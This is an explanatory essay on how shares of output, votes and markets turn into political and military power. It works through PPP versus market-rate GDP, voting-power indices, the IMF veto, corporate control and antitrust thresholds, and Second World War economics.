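# How economic share becomes political and strategic power, and which thresholds matter

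## What economic share and power mean, and how each is measured

Economic share is the fraction of a stated total that one actor produces, owns or supplies, such as a country's part of world output, a family's part of national wealth, or a company's part of the sales of one chemical. Power is the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do, or to prevail when they resist. Rulers have long used economic share to gain power by taxing a large economy to pay for an army, lending on conditions, or closing a market to a neighbour. Conversion means turning economic resources into votes, access, leverage or military force, and economists and political scientists disagree about how much share it requires.

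It is impossible to say what an actor that produces a quarter, half or nine tenths of output can make others do without specifying the output, the actor and the demand. "Output" and "actor" could each mean several things, and changing a tariff is a much smaller concession for a neighbour than giving up a province.

### A share of what, and held by whom

The broadest total in common use is world output, the sum of every country's gross domestic product (GDP). GDP is the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year, less the inputs its firms buy from one another. World manufacturing output is narrower. It excludes the rents, restaurants and hospitals that make up much of a rich country's GDP, so it comes closer to measuring what a country could build in a long war. Wealth is a stock, while output is a yearly flow. A person can spend a large part of a fortune built up over decades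 in one year, on a newspaper or an election campaign, so annual income is not a measure of how much they could spend.

The narrowest total is the market for a single good, where it matters whether a country's share is of sales or of purchases. According to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) finds that the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of the world's net import demand for chips and other AI hardware. Buyers that large can hurt a seller that has no other customers, but they also have the most to lose if sellers stop supplying them.

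A share can belong to a state, a bloc of states that act together, a firm or a person. In 2025 the United States had 9.9% of world exports of goods and services, and the Group of Seven (G7), a bloc of large, rich economies that includes the United States, had 29.8%, according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). Which figure is relevant depends on whether the seven governments are acting together. They may agree on sanctions against an enemy and then disagree over tariffs the next month.

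Comparing a company's revenue with a country's GDP, as newspapers often do, overstates the company's size, because revenue includes the cost of inputs bought from other firms, while GDP counts only value added. A carmaker that sells $100 billion of cars and buys $80 billion of parts and materials has added $20 billion to output, and only that $20 billion is comparable to GDP. A firm that holds an economic share also does not always decide how to use it. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print advanced chips, but the American and Dutch governments decide whether it may sell them to China.

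### Two ways of counting world output

To add up the output of countries with different currencies, statisticians have to convert it into one currency, usually the dollar. They can do this in two ways, and which country ranks first depends on the method.

One way to compare economies uses market exchange rates, the prices at which banks trade currencies. The other uses purchasing power parity (PPP), an exchange rate that statisticians calculate by pricing the same basket of goods and services in each country. WIFO's *GDP per capita at purchasing-power parity by economy* explains that an income worth the same number of dollars at market rates buys more where prices are lower, and that PPP rates adjust for the difference, with the United States as the base.

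The latest forecasts come from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in October. At market rates, they put American GDP in 2026 at $32.64 trillion and Chinese GDP at $21.55 trillion, out of a world total of just over $128 trillion, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). *20 nền kinh tế lớn nhất thế giới*, a ranking of the same forecasts by the Vietnamese newspaper VnEconomy, puts China's PPP GDP at $44.6 trillion, about 37% larger than America's. The table shows the market-rate figures as shares, alongside the IMF's PPP shares for 2025.

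| Total | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| World output, market exchange rates, 2026 | about 25.5% | about 16.8% |
| World output, PPP, 2025 | 14.6% | 19.6% |
| World exports of goods and services, 2025 | 9.9% | 11.7% |
| World population, 2025 | 4.3% | 17.5% |

The American share drops by about eleven points from the first row to the second, though American output is the same in both. Because the United States is the base country, its GDP in dollars stays the same under PPP, while other countries' GDPs change. China's roughly doubles, because a dollar changed into yuan buys about twice as much in China as it would in the United States. The world total rises from $128 trillion to about $225 trillion. In the World Bank's *ICP 2021*, the most recent of these to use prices collected worldwide, the high-income countries' share is nearly sixteen percentage points larger at market rates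 than under PPP, because their prices are higher.

The right measure depends on the question. Market rates suit questions about what a state can buy or finance abroad, such as imported weapons, oil, foreign aid or a stake in another country's ports, because foreigners want payment at the market rate. PPP suits questions about what a state can do at home in its own currency, such as how many soldiers it can pay, or how many kilometres of road or simple artillery shells it can produce. It is a poor guide to what a country can import, because low prices for local services don't lower the price of foreign machinery. The IMF roughly follows this division, using PPP weights to average growth rates across countries and market rates to add up trade balances and foreign debts.

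Whether China has drawn level with the United States depends on the measure of output. At PPP, China's economy overtook the American one in 2014. At market exchange rates, it is still only about two-thirds the size. Anyone who claims that something changes when a challenger draws level has to say which measure they mean. It can matter just as much whether the share is of world output or world investment. *The World in PPP* (2026), by the Indian prime minister's Economic Advisory Council (EAC-PM), puts China's share of world investment at almost 30% at PPP, up from 6.4% in 1992. That is about one and a half times its share of output, and investment adds to what a country can produce later.

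### What it means to have power over someone

Economists have mostly used "economic power" to mean a monopolist's ability to charge more than a good costs to make. In *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) argue that this leaves out most of what people mean when they call a bank or a government powerful. They return to the political scientist Robert Dahl's 1957 definition, under which A has power over B to the degree that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. That could be paying a higher price, voting differently at the United Nations, or refusing to sell to a third country.

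Dahl also proposed measuring power as the difference between two probabilities. Suppose a parliament has a 40% chance of passing a tax cut if the country's largest employer keeps quiet, and a 70% chance if the employer threatens to move its factories. The employer's power over that parliament on that bill is 30 percentage points. Usually only one of the two probabilities can be observed, which is a persistent problem throughout the field. If a small state always votes with its largest customer, it may be obeying that customer or simply agreeing with it, and a correlation between trade and votes cannot distinguish the two.

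Influence, coercion, and control are different kinds of power. Influence is the broadest and covers anything that changes another actor's choice, including persuasion and payment. Coercion is influence through the threat of a loss. The target could refuse, but refusing would leave it worse off than giving in. Control means that the target's refusal makes no difference, as when one shareholder has more than half the votes or an army occupies the capital. Joseph Nye, whom Clayton and colleagues quote, similarly divided influence into threats, payments, and attraction, which leads people to want what the influencer wants. A state can also have power without giving orders. If it wrote the rules of a treaty or a payments system, it may get its way for decades because others follow them.

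Clayton and colleagues offer a way to calculate coercive power. A target country gives in to a stronger state's demand only if doing so leaves it no worse off than refusing and taking the punishment. If refusal would lower its income from 100 to 90, the most the stronger state can extract with that threat is a concession that the target values at 10. The strength of the threat therefore depends on what the target would lose, which may have little to do with the size of the threatening state.

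### Having resources and using them

A large economy is only what Dahl called a base of power, which is inert until somebody uses it to change how others behave. A government may lack the tax system to collect its country's wealth or the agreement at home to spend it. It may also need most of the country's output to feed and police its own people. What remains after those costs is the state's net resources. Even a state with ample resources may be unwilling to carry out its threats, because if it stops selling to a customer it loses that customer, and the customer knows this. Clayton and colleagues suggest that a state that makes threats repeatedly may carry one out at a loss so that the next target believes it.

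David Baldwin, a political scientist who wrote on economic statecraft, raised a deeper objection to adding up a country's assets and calling the sum its power. He thought those assets were much less liquid than money, because a resource gives power only over particular actors in particular matters. A resource that settles one dispute may be useless in another. A nuclear arsenal, for example, does not help to collect a debt. On this view, the question "how powerful is China?" is incomplete unless it specifies over whom and to do what, and a powerful country may fail to get its way simply because it has the wrong resources for the job.

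Much of the history of economic pressure supports Baldwin, but not all of it. During the Suez crisis of 1956, Britain was holding the pound at a fixed rate while speculators sold it, and the United States threatened to withdraw its support for British reserves. Britain pulled its troops out of the canal zone. Financial resources had decided a military question, which is surprising on a strict reading of Baldwin. But the threat worked because Britain was defending its currency at the time, and it would have had much less force against a country with a floating exchange rate and ample reserves. Western governments that restricted purchases of Russian oil and gas after the invasion of Ukraine had a far larger combined economy than Russia's, but the measures did less than they hoped because China and India kept buying. Money is probably easier to convert into other things than tanks are, but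 the conversion takes time and its success depends on the target's alternatives.

### Putting concentration into one number

A share describes one actor. To describe how a whole total divides among its holders, economists most often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If four suppliers hold 40, 30, 20 and 10% of a market, the squares of their shares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, and the index is their sum, 3,000. It would be 2,500 for four equal suppliers and 10,000 for a monopolist. Squaring gives large shares extra weight, so the index rises to 3,400 if the two smallest suppliers merge into one with 30%.

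Albert Hirschman developed the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to study the power of states. He had watched Germany put economic pressure on its neighbours before the war, and in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) he used the index to measure how far each country's trade between 1925 and 1938 depended on a few partners. Economists later adopted it to study competition between firms, and Maggiori (2026) notes in *Geoeconomics* that it lost its connection to the power of countries. In 1964 Hirschman complained that people named the index after Gini, who had not invented it, or after Herfindahl, who had reinvented it.

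Calculated from the IMF's PPP shares, the index for world output is about 750 if each state counts separately, which is low. It rises to about 1,300 if the G7 counts as one actor, even though no country's production has changed. The index can also fail to show dominance. A market with two sellers at 50% each scores 5,000, while a market with one seller at 70% and thirty at 1% each scores 4,930, although most people would say only the second has a dominant firm. The index measures how concentrated a total is, so judging whether one actor can dictate to the rest requires looking at the individual shares.

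### What would count as a threshold

A threshold is a share at which a small further gain brings a disproportionate change in power. On a graph of an actor's power against its share, the line has a kink or a jump at that point. Voting is the clearest case. In a company where a simple majority decides everything, a shareholder who goes from 50 to 51% of the votes gains control of every decision, while going from 48 to 49% adds very little if the other shareholders vote together.

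Many relations between share and power do not look like that. Clayton and colleagues derive a formula for the damage that a state can do by cutting off a target's supplies. In their model the target is a small economy that takes world prices as given, balances its trade and can replace lost inputs with others to a fixed degree. If s is the share of the target's spending that goes on goods the stronger state can withhold, the damage is proportional to

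log(1 / (1 − s))

where the constant in front is larger when the lost goods are harder to replace. For a share of a quarter the expression equals 0.29, for a half 0.69, for nine tenths 2.30 and for 99% 4.61. So under these assumptions an actor with nine tenths can do about eight times as much damage as an actor with a quarter. That is one answer to the opening question, for one kind of power and one total, and the total is the target's spending and not the output of the world.

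The curve rises by 0.0198 between a share of 49 and 50% and by 0.0202 between 50 and 51%, so nothing special happens at one half. On a smooth curve, each point of share adds about as much as the one before it, and an analyst who marks a share as the start of "dominance" could just as well have marked one a few points lower. A smooth curve can still be very steep. On a closely related curve, Maggiori labels the far end, where a state controls almost the whole supply of an input, a chokepoint, and going from 90 to 99% there doubles the damage. Whether this steep stretch counts as a threshold is partly a matter of definition, since the model gives no exact share at which it begins. A real kink needs a cause, such as a voting rule or a winner-take-all contest.

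Four thresholds come up often. A blocking minority is a share below one half, often a quarter or a third, that lets its holder stop decisions that need more than a simple majority. Parity is the point at which a challenger's resources equal those of the leading state, so the leader can no longer count on winning by size. A majority is more than half of the relevant resources, so its holder has more than all the others combined. Near-total control of one input may let an actor with a modest share of world output halt production in much larger economies.

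## Shares that rules turn into votes, vetoes and control

Two of these thresholds, the blocking minority and the majority, usually come from written rules. A treaty or a company's articles set how many votes each member has and how many a decision needs, so anyone can work out in advance who can pass or block a proposal. States that fight instead of voting have no such rules, and voting arithmetic does not apply to them unchanged.

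### Why power jumps near half the votes

In weighted voting, members cast different numbers of votes, and a proposal passes once the votes in favour reach a required total. A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. When the European Economic Community had six members, France, Germany and Italy each had four votes in its Council, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. Passing a proposal required twelve votes. The other five members' votes always added up to an even number, so they either reached twelve without Luxembourg or fell at least two short, and Luxembourg's vote could never change the outcome. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, cites Luxembourg as probably the most famous case of a voter with weight but no power.

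Shapley and Shubik proposed a measure for such cases in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). If members join the supporters of a proposal one at a time, the member whose votes first bring the total to the required majority is pivotal. A member's Shapley-Shubik index is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which that member is pivotal.

Three shareholders, A, B and C, can join a coalition in six orders. The table shows who is pivotal in each order when a decision needs more than half the votes.

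| Joining order | A 49, B 49, C 2 | A 50, B 49, C 1 | A 51, B 48, C 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B | B | A |
| A, C, B | C | C | A |
| B, A, C | A | A | A |
| B, C, A | C | A | A |
| C, A, B | A | A | A |
| C, B, A | B | A | A |
| Power of A, B and C | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1, 0, 0 |

If shareholders A, B and C hold 49%, 49% and 2%, and a decision needs more than half the votes, any two of them can win together. C's 2% is therefore as useful to a partner as B's 49%, and each shareholder has a third of the power. The same is true of holdings of 34%, 33% and 33%, or any other three-way split in which nobody reaches half. At exactly 50%, A still needs a partner, but B and C can no longer win without A, so A's power doubles. At 51%, A needs nobody. The increase from 49% to 51% triples A's power only because it takes A past the voting threshold.

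The jump also depends on the other holders being few and large. Suppose that A owns a fraction w of the votes, no more than half, and that thousands of small holders own the rest. A is pivotal if the small holders who join first bring the total close enough to half for A's votes to carry it over. The chance of that is

w / (1 − w)

Against scattered opponents, a holding of one fifth gives 25% of the power, one third gives 50%, two fifths gives 67% and one half gives 100%. Power therefore rises steadily with share and stays above it throughout this range.

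Both results are calculated as if every joining order were equally likely, but real voters have allies. If B and C always vote together, their combined 51% outvotes A's 49%, and A has no voting power. The index measures power under a rule before anyone knows who agrees with whom, so it can't predict a particular vote.

### The American veto at the IMF

Many companies have rules that allow a blocking minority. Changing a British company's articles takes 75% of the votes cast, so anyone with more than 25% can prevent it. Volkswagen requires more than 80% for its most important decisions, so the German state of Lower Saxony can block them with its 20% of the votes.

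The best-known blocking minority among states is at the IMF. Each member has a quota, which sets how much it pays in and most of its votes. Governments negotiate the quotas, using a formula only as a guide. The formula gives half its weight to the size of the economy and the rest to openness to trade and capital, the variability of foreign receipts, and reserves. To measure size, the IMF (2010) blended GDP at market exchange rates (60%) with GDP at PPP (40%). The IMF also divides 5.502% of all votes equally among the members, which helps the smallest.

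Ordinary IMF decisions take a simple majority, but major ones take 70 or 85% of the total votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*. The United States has 16.49%, so it can block any decision that needs 85%. No other country can do this alone, since Japan comes next with 6.14% and China has 6.08%. Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands could do it together, with 16.04%. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa have 14.15% between them, which is less than one percentage point short.

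Petróczy calculated each member's power with the Banzhaf index, which counts the winning coalitions that would lose if the member left and ignores joining orders. Before the scores are scaled to add up to 100%, a member's score equals Dahl's difference between two probabilities if all the others vote by tossing a coin. Under a simple majority, the United States has 23.26% of the power, well above its share of the votes. Under the 85% rule, it has 2.91%, exactly the same as Japan, China and Germany.

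That second figure follows from the coin-tossing, though it looks absurd for the only country with a veto. Very few random coalitions reach 85%, and most of those that do would fall below it if they lost either Japan or the United States. In practice, IMF governments negotiate before they vote, so a proposal may come to a vote with every member but one behind it. Only the United States can block a proposal with that much support. The veto doesn't help the United States pass proposals, and even under a simple majority it would need the support of members with another third of the votes.

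China's share of votes is far below its share of output. On the 60–40 blend of market-rate shares for 2026 and PPP shares for 2025, China produces about 18% of world output and the United States about 21%. China's vote share is roughly a third of its output share, while the US vote share is nearly four-fifths of its output share. Japan has slightly more votes than China, although its economy is less than a quarter the size.

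The lag persists partly because changing quotas takes 85% of the vote and so needs American consent, as *Survival of the International Monetary Fund and Global Economic Cooperation* (2019) points out. Reforms that members agreed on in 2010 took effect only in 2016, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*. In 2018 the leaders of the Group of Twenty (G20), a forum of large economies, again promised to give fast-growing economies larger shares. The next review ended without any increase, and the one after it, in December 2023, raised all quotas in proportion and left the American voting share unchanged.

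Members set the IMF's 85% threshold by bargaining, not from a study of economic power. Until the 1970s, the highest majority the IMF required was 80%. Members raised it to 85% while the US share of the votes was falling, which preserved the US veto.

### Controlling a company with a tenth or a fifth of the votes

In a large listed company, a shareholder with far less than half the votes can often choose the board, because many small shareholders do not vote. If turnout is below 40%, for example, a holder with 20% outvotes all the others combined, who cast less than 20%.

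Even full turnout may not help small shareholders unless they organise. Suppose one investor has 10% of the votes and 900 others have 0.1% each. If the 900 decide independently and are as likely to vote yes as no, their votes nearly cancel out, and the 10% holder decides the result more than 99% of the time. The w / (1 − w) formula gives the same investor a power of 11%. The results differ because independent coin-toss votes almost always split close to evenly, whereas the formula's random joining orders make lopsided votes as common as close ones. A 10% holder therefore dominates when small shareholders have no common view, but can lose badly when bad news turns them all the same way.

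La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1998), in *Corporate Ownership Around the World*, looked for controlling shareholders in the twenty largest listed companies in each of 27 mostly rich economies in the mid-1990s. They traced holdings through chains of companies to the person, family or state at the top. They counted a company as controlled if someone had more than 20% of the votes, because they judged that this is usually enough for effective control. They then repeated the analysis at 10%, partly because most countries require holders of that size to disclose their stakes.

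With the 20% cut-off, 36% of the companies had no controlling shareholder, families controlled 30% and states 18%. With the 10% cut-off, only 24% had no controlling shareholder. Britain was an outlier, since none of its twenty companies had a holder above 20%. La Porta and colleagues support the 20% cut-off by noting that most of the controlling owners also took part in management. That suggests a 20% stake is often enough for control, but it does not show that control begins there.

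The 20% rule can miss control, as one of La Porta and colleagues' own cases shows. Peter Munk, the founder, chairman and chief executive of the Canadian mining company Barrick Gold, controlled a holding company with 16.3% of Barrick's votes. Barrick had no controlling shareholder under the rule, though La Porta and colleagues write that Munk evidently controlled it. Aminadav and Papaioannou (2016), in *Corporate Control around the World*, avoided relying on a single cut-off by applying the Shapley-Shubik index to more than 40,000 listed companies in 127 countries. Under this index, the power of a 16% holder depends on who owns the other 84%.

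Munk's position also shows how far control can exceed ownership. He had 79.7% of the holding company's votes but only 7.3% of its capital, and the holding company owned 16.3% of Barrick, so his claim on Barrick's profits by that route was about 1.2%. He combined a pyramid, in which a person controls one listed company that controls another, with dual-class shares, some of which carry more votes than others. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder has a majority with just over 9% of the company. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through ten-vote shares.

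Dual-class shares let shareholders in some companies in the 1990s sample hold far more of the votes than of the capital. At the Swedish engineering group ABB, a buyer could get 20% of the votes with 4.46% of the capital. But across all the large companies, buying 20% of the votes required 18.6% of the capital on average, so most owners made little use of dual-class shares. Pyramids were more common and were used in 26% of the companies with a controlling shareholder.

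Under takeover law in Britain and Germany, anyone who reaches 30% of a listed company's votes must offer to buy out the remaining shareholders. The rule lets small shareholders sell when control changes hands, and 30% is a regulator's judgement about where control usually starts. The threshold also gives an investor who wants influence without paying for the whole company a strong reason to stop at 29.9%. American federal law has no such rule.

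### Market shares that count as evidence of power

Competition law also attaches consequences to market share. Courts and regulators treat a high share as a sign that a firm can probably raise prices or shut out rivals, and then restrict what it may do. Unlike a majority of votes, 51% of sales gives a firm no power to give its competitors orders.

European Union law usually treats a firm with 50% of a market as dominant. In 1991 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of AKZO, a Dutch chemicals group that had cut its prices to drive a smaller British rival out of part of the organic peroxides market. The court held that a 50% market share is in itself evidence of a dominant position, barring exceptional circumstances. The European Commission kept that threshold in guidelines adopted in September 2026. According to Dechert's *‘Abuse Of Dominance’ Guidelines Adopted* (2026), a firm must hold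 the 50% share over a sustained period, and dominance is generally unlikely below 40% unless customers depend on the firm or its competitors cannot expand. A 2024 draft had suggested that even a firm with 10% might be dominant, and Mondaq's *New EU Guidelines On Abusive Exclusionary Conduct* reports that the Commission reworked the draft after heavy criticism.

These lines come from case law, and economic theory gives no reason for a jump at 50%. In 1981 William Landes and Richard Posner derived a formula for the markup of a dominant firm, meaning the part of its price that exceeds the cost of producing one more unit. They assumed that all sellers offer the same good and that the smaller ones take the price as given. If s is the firm's market share, the markup is

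s / (d + r(1 − s))

where d is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, and r is the percentage by which rivals raise their output. If d is 1 and r is 2, the markup is 18% of the price at a share of 40%, 25% at a share of 50% and 33% at a share of 60%. But if rivals cannot expand at all, r is zero, and a firm with 40% of the market has a markup of 40%. The Commission's exception for competitors that cannot expand therefore makes economic sense, and a 40% firm can have more power over price than a 60% firm in a different market.

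American merger law uses lower figures because it aims to stop market power before it forms. The two federal competition agencies issued merger guidelines in 2023 and were still using them in the third quarter of 2026, as Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) shows. Under these guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by more than 100 points and either the index ends up above 1,800 or the merged firm has more than 30% of the market. A merger of firms with shares of a and b per cent adds 2ab to the index, so a firm with 29% that buys a rival with 2% adds 116 points and meets the test. The companies can rebut the presumption in court.

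Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) traces the 30% figure to a 1963 Supreme Court ruling against a merger of two Philadelphia banks. The Court declined to name the smallest share that would be a threat and said only that 30% clearly was one. The index threshold was 1,800 from 1982 to 2010, then 2,500, and then 1,800 again, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines*. American law requires a much larger share before it treats an existing firm as a monopolist. In a 1945 case against the aluminium producer Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% was enough, that 60 or 64% was doubtful and that 33% was certainly too little. A firm with 55% of its market would thus be presumed dominant under EU law but would probably not be a monopolist by Hand's standard.

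## How output becomes military strength

A vote count turns shares into decisions at once. Turning a country's output into an army takes years, and a government loses something at every stage. In a poor country, people eat most of what they produce. The state can tax or borrow only part of the rest and spends only part of its revenue on soldiers and weapons, which an incompetent army may then waste. As a rough formula, military strength equals

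(Y − cN) × t × m × e

where Y is total output, N is the population, c is the cost of feeding, policing and protecting one person, t is the fraction of the surplus that the state raises, m is the fraction of its revenue that it spends on force, and e is the fighting ability it gets for each dollar.

Because the terms multiply, doubling a state's tax take adds as much strength as doubling its surplus. A poor country's surplus is very sensitive to changes in output. If average income is 25% above the cost of upkeep, a 10% rise in income increases the surplus by half. But the formula has no threshold at any particular share of world output, and one state can be many times stronger than another with the same share.

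### Net resources

Political scientists who study war statistically have most often measured power with the Composite Index of National Capability, which averages a state's shares of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. The index deducts nothing for upkeep, so a huge population raises a state's score even if the state can barely feed it. On this index, the Soviet Union ranked above the United States for most of the 1970s and 1980s, and China passed the United States in the 1990s, when American output at market exchange rates was still several times China's.

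Michael Beckley, in *The Power of Nations* (2018), proposed measuring a country's net resources by subtracting its liabilities from its assets. Nobody has such accounts for the past two centuries, so he approximated net resources by multiplying GDP by GDP per head. This equals Y²/N, where Y is GDP and N is population, so if two countries have the same GDP, the one with half the population scores twice as high. According to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a discussion of his book, he also uses GDP per head as a proxy for military efficiency.

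China and Japan just before the Second World War are a good worked example. The table's population and output figures come from Harrison (1998), in *The Economics of World War II*, and exclude Manchuria and Japan's other colonies.

| 1938, in 1990 dollars at PPP | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 411.7 million | 71.9 million |
| Output | $320.5 billion | $169.4 billion |
| Output per head | $778 | $2,356 |
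| Output left after $400 a head for subsistence | $156 billion | $141 billion |
| Output × output per head (China = 100) | 100 | 160 |

China's output was nearly twice Japan's, but Beckley's proxy puts Japan 60% ahead. Subtracting $400 a head for bare subsistence, a figure economic historians often use at these prices, leaves China slightly ahead. By this method, Japan would lead by 60% only if upkeep cost about $585 a head, three-quarters of the average Chinese income. Upkeep could be that high, since it includes policing and defending a vast and divided country, but nobody has measured it.

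Japan invaded China in 1937, and the Chinese economy disintegrated under the attack. But Japan could not finish the war, because China was too large to occupy and the part Japan held was too poor and rebellious to exploit. Measures that divide output by population leave out the protection that size gives a defender.

Beckley reported that his proxy predicted the outcomes of great-power wars and disputes over two centuries better than gross measures such as GDP and the composite index, but those measures are weak predictors. In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle found that the side with the larger output won about 60% of twentieth-century wars, and the side with more soldiers won about half. In 2019 Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel found that states' relative scores on the composite index were barely better than random guessing at predicting how military disputes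 end. They then trained a machine-learning model on the index's six components, and its improvement over guessing was about ten times as large. The components evidently contain useful information that a simple average loses.

Harrison's figures allow a small test of Beckley's proxy. In 1942, the Allied great powers had a combined score 2.7 times that of the Axis powers and a combined output 2.1 times as large, and they won the war. But Germany's score was 2.3 times the Soviet Union's, even though the Soviet Union did most of the fighting that destroyed the German army.

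The proxy is even more sensitive than GDP to the choice of exchange rate, because it squares output. On the IMF's figures, the United States scores about 2.2 times as high as China at PPP and about nine times as high at market rates. Both results support Beckley's view that America is well ahead. But Lind (2024) argues in *Back to Bipolarity* that China's rise has brought back a world with two leading powers. China already has more warships than the United States, which is hard to reconcile with a ninefold gap in resources.

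### Taxes and credit

China's defeats in the nineteenth century are the standard example of why gross output is a poor measure of power. Angus Maddison estimated that China produced about a third of world output in 1820 and Britain about 5%. China's output was still nearly twice Britain's in 1870, but by then Britain had beaten China in two wars, taken Hong Kong and forced China to open its ports.

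GDP times GDP per head fits this history better than GDP does. On Maddison's figures, China's score was 2.2 times Britain's in 1820, but by 1870 Britain's was 3.2 times China's. If both scores changed at a steady rate, they crossed around 1840, during the First Opium War. By this measure the two countries were about equally strong during the war, yet Britain won easily with a force far smaller than China's army.

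Taxation accounts for part of the difference. The Qing government collected perhaps 2 or 3% of China's output, while the British government collected about a tenth of Britain's. Their revenues were therefore similar, although China's economy was about four times as large. But Britain was spending more than half its revenue on interest on old war debts, so a bigger budget cannot explain its easy victory. Technology, and how Britain used it, explains much of it. Steamships took British guns up Chinese rivers, and in 1842 the expedition blocked the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing.

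A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler included taxation in their measure of power in *The War Ledger* (1980). They estimated how much a government would normally collect from an economy like its own, since mines and exports are easier to tax than subsistence farms. They divided actual taxes by that estimate to measure political extraction, then multiplied output by the result. Suppose a country has an output of 100 and its government collects 30 where 15 would be normal, while its rival has an output of 150 and collects 15 where 30 would be normal. After the adjustment, the country with the smaller economy leads by 200 to 75.

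Organski and Kugler used the adjustment to explain the outcomes of several wars after 1945 that could not be predicted from output alone, including North Vietnam's success against the South. But they tested it on only a few conflicts, and a government may keep taxes low by choice rather than because it can't collect more. The United States spent 2% of its national income on its military in 1940 and 42% in 1943, so its peacetime budget was a poor guide to what it could raise.

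A state that can borrow can spend more in wartime than it collects in taxes. John Brewer's *The Sinews of Power* (1989) describes how eighteenth-century Britain used taxes and credit to fight France, which had about three times its population and a larger economy. Parliament's approval made British taxes easier to collect, and they took roughly twice the share of income that French taxes did. Much of the money came from the excise, a tax on goods such as beer, soap and candles. Salaried officials collected it, and their number grew from about 1,200 in 1690 to nearly 5,000 in the 1780s. The French crown left much of its tax collection to private contractors, who kept part of the proceeds.

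Investors lent to Britain at low rates because they could see its steady revenue and trusted Parliament to pay them. At 3.5% interest, each extra £1 million of yearly tax covers the interest on nearly £29 million of debt, while at 7% it covers the interest on only about £14 million. Britain's debt rose from about £17 million in 1697 to more than £240 million after the American War of Independence. The French crown had a history of partial default and paid more to borrow.

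Britain used the money to build a dominant navy and pay allies to supply soldiers on the continent, but this was not always enough to win. It lost its American colonies after France, Spain and the Netherlands joined the war against it, even though it still had the better credit.

### Output in the Second World War

The great powers fought the Second World War for years and used most of the resources they could raise, so output had time to affect the outcome. The table shows Allied output divided by Axis output. The middle column is Harrison's and uses the 1942 coalitions for every year, including those when the United States was neutral. The right-hand column uses his data but counts only the great powers fighting in Europe at the time, and from 1942 also those fighting in the Pacific. Both columns leave out the British and French empires.

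| Year | Coalitions of 1942 | Great powers actually at war |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 1940, after the fall of France | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| 1941, after the attack on the Soviet Union | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 1942 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 1943 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1944 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 1945 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Germany produced less than Britain and France together in 1939, but it beat France in six weeks. For the next year Britain faced an enemy bloc with twice its output. Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union made the two sides about equal in output, and America's entry in December 1941 gave the Allies twice the Axis's output. Harrison argues that military skill mattered more than economic size until about then, and that economic size mattered more from 1942, once the Axis had failed to win quickly.

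Conquest added less to Axis strength than the prewar output of the conquered territory would suggest. At prewar incomes, the Allied territories outside China would have produced only 1.1 times as much as the territory under Axis control in 1942. But incomes fell under occupation, and Germany could extract little from the farming regions of the east. It took 30 to 40% of the wartime output of France, the Netherlands and Norway, and got as much food from France as from all the Soviet territory it occupied. Richer regions had a surplus to take, as well as the railways and officials needed to collect it.

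In 1943 Germany devoted 70% of its national income to the war, Britain 55%, the United States 42% and Italy 21%. America's 42% came to nearly $590 billion in 1990 dollars, more than Germany's entire output of $426 billion. Harrison concludes that it hardly mattered how fully Italy or Japan mobilised, because even a high percentage of their output was small compared with British and American resources.

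Output is a worse guide to military strength on the eastern front. Soviet output fell to about 70% of Germany's in 1942, and the Soviet Union spent just over 60% of it on the war, a similar share to Germany's. Yet that year Soviet factories made 24,400 tanks and self-propelled guns to Germany's 6,200, and nearly twice as many combat aircraft. Soviet industry mass-produced a few standard designs, whereas German firms made smaller batches and kept changing the designs. Germany also had to pay for submarines and air defences, and the Soviet Union received American aid.

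Harrison treats the Soviet Union as an exception to a general rule that poor economies disintegrate under heavy attack, as Russia's did in the First World War and China's after 1937. Soviet planners could keep the economy together partly because the state's food procurement system stopped farmers from denying food to the towns. In the formula's terms, the Soviet Union made up for a smaller surplus by taking a larger share of it and getting more weapons for its money.

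Some of the later ratios are partly results of the fighting. The Allied lead of five to one in 1945 reflects the collapse of the German and Japanese economies under bombing, blockade and invasion, so it cannot explain why Germany and Japan lost. The figures for 1938 to 1942 are better evidence, though they are uncertain. Estimates of American output growth between 1940 and 1945, for example, differ from 56% in Harrison's series to 72% in *The Economics of the Second World War*. The ratios also show no threshold at two to one, since the Allies took more than three years to win after reaching it.

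### Wars that the stronger side lost

Biddle argues that the result of a battle depends heavily on force employment, or how an army uses its soldiers and weapons. Since the First World War, armies have had so much firepower that troops who advance in the open die quickly. To survive, soldiers have to use cover, spread out and move in small groups while others fire on the enemy. Commanders also have to hold reserves well behind the front. These methods require training and initiative from junior officers, and many armies never master them.

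In Operation Goodwood in July 1944, the British attacked near Caen with more than 1,000 tanks and control of the air. Outnumbered German troops in deep defensive positions stopped them after a few miles and knocked out hundreds of tanks. Britain's greater output did not win the battle, but it helped in the campaign because Britain could replace its losses more easily than Germany could.

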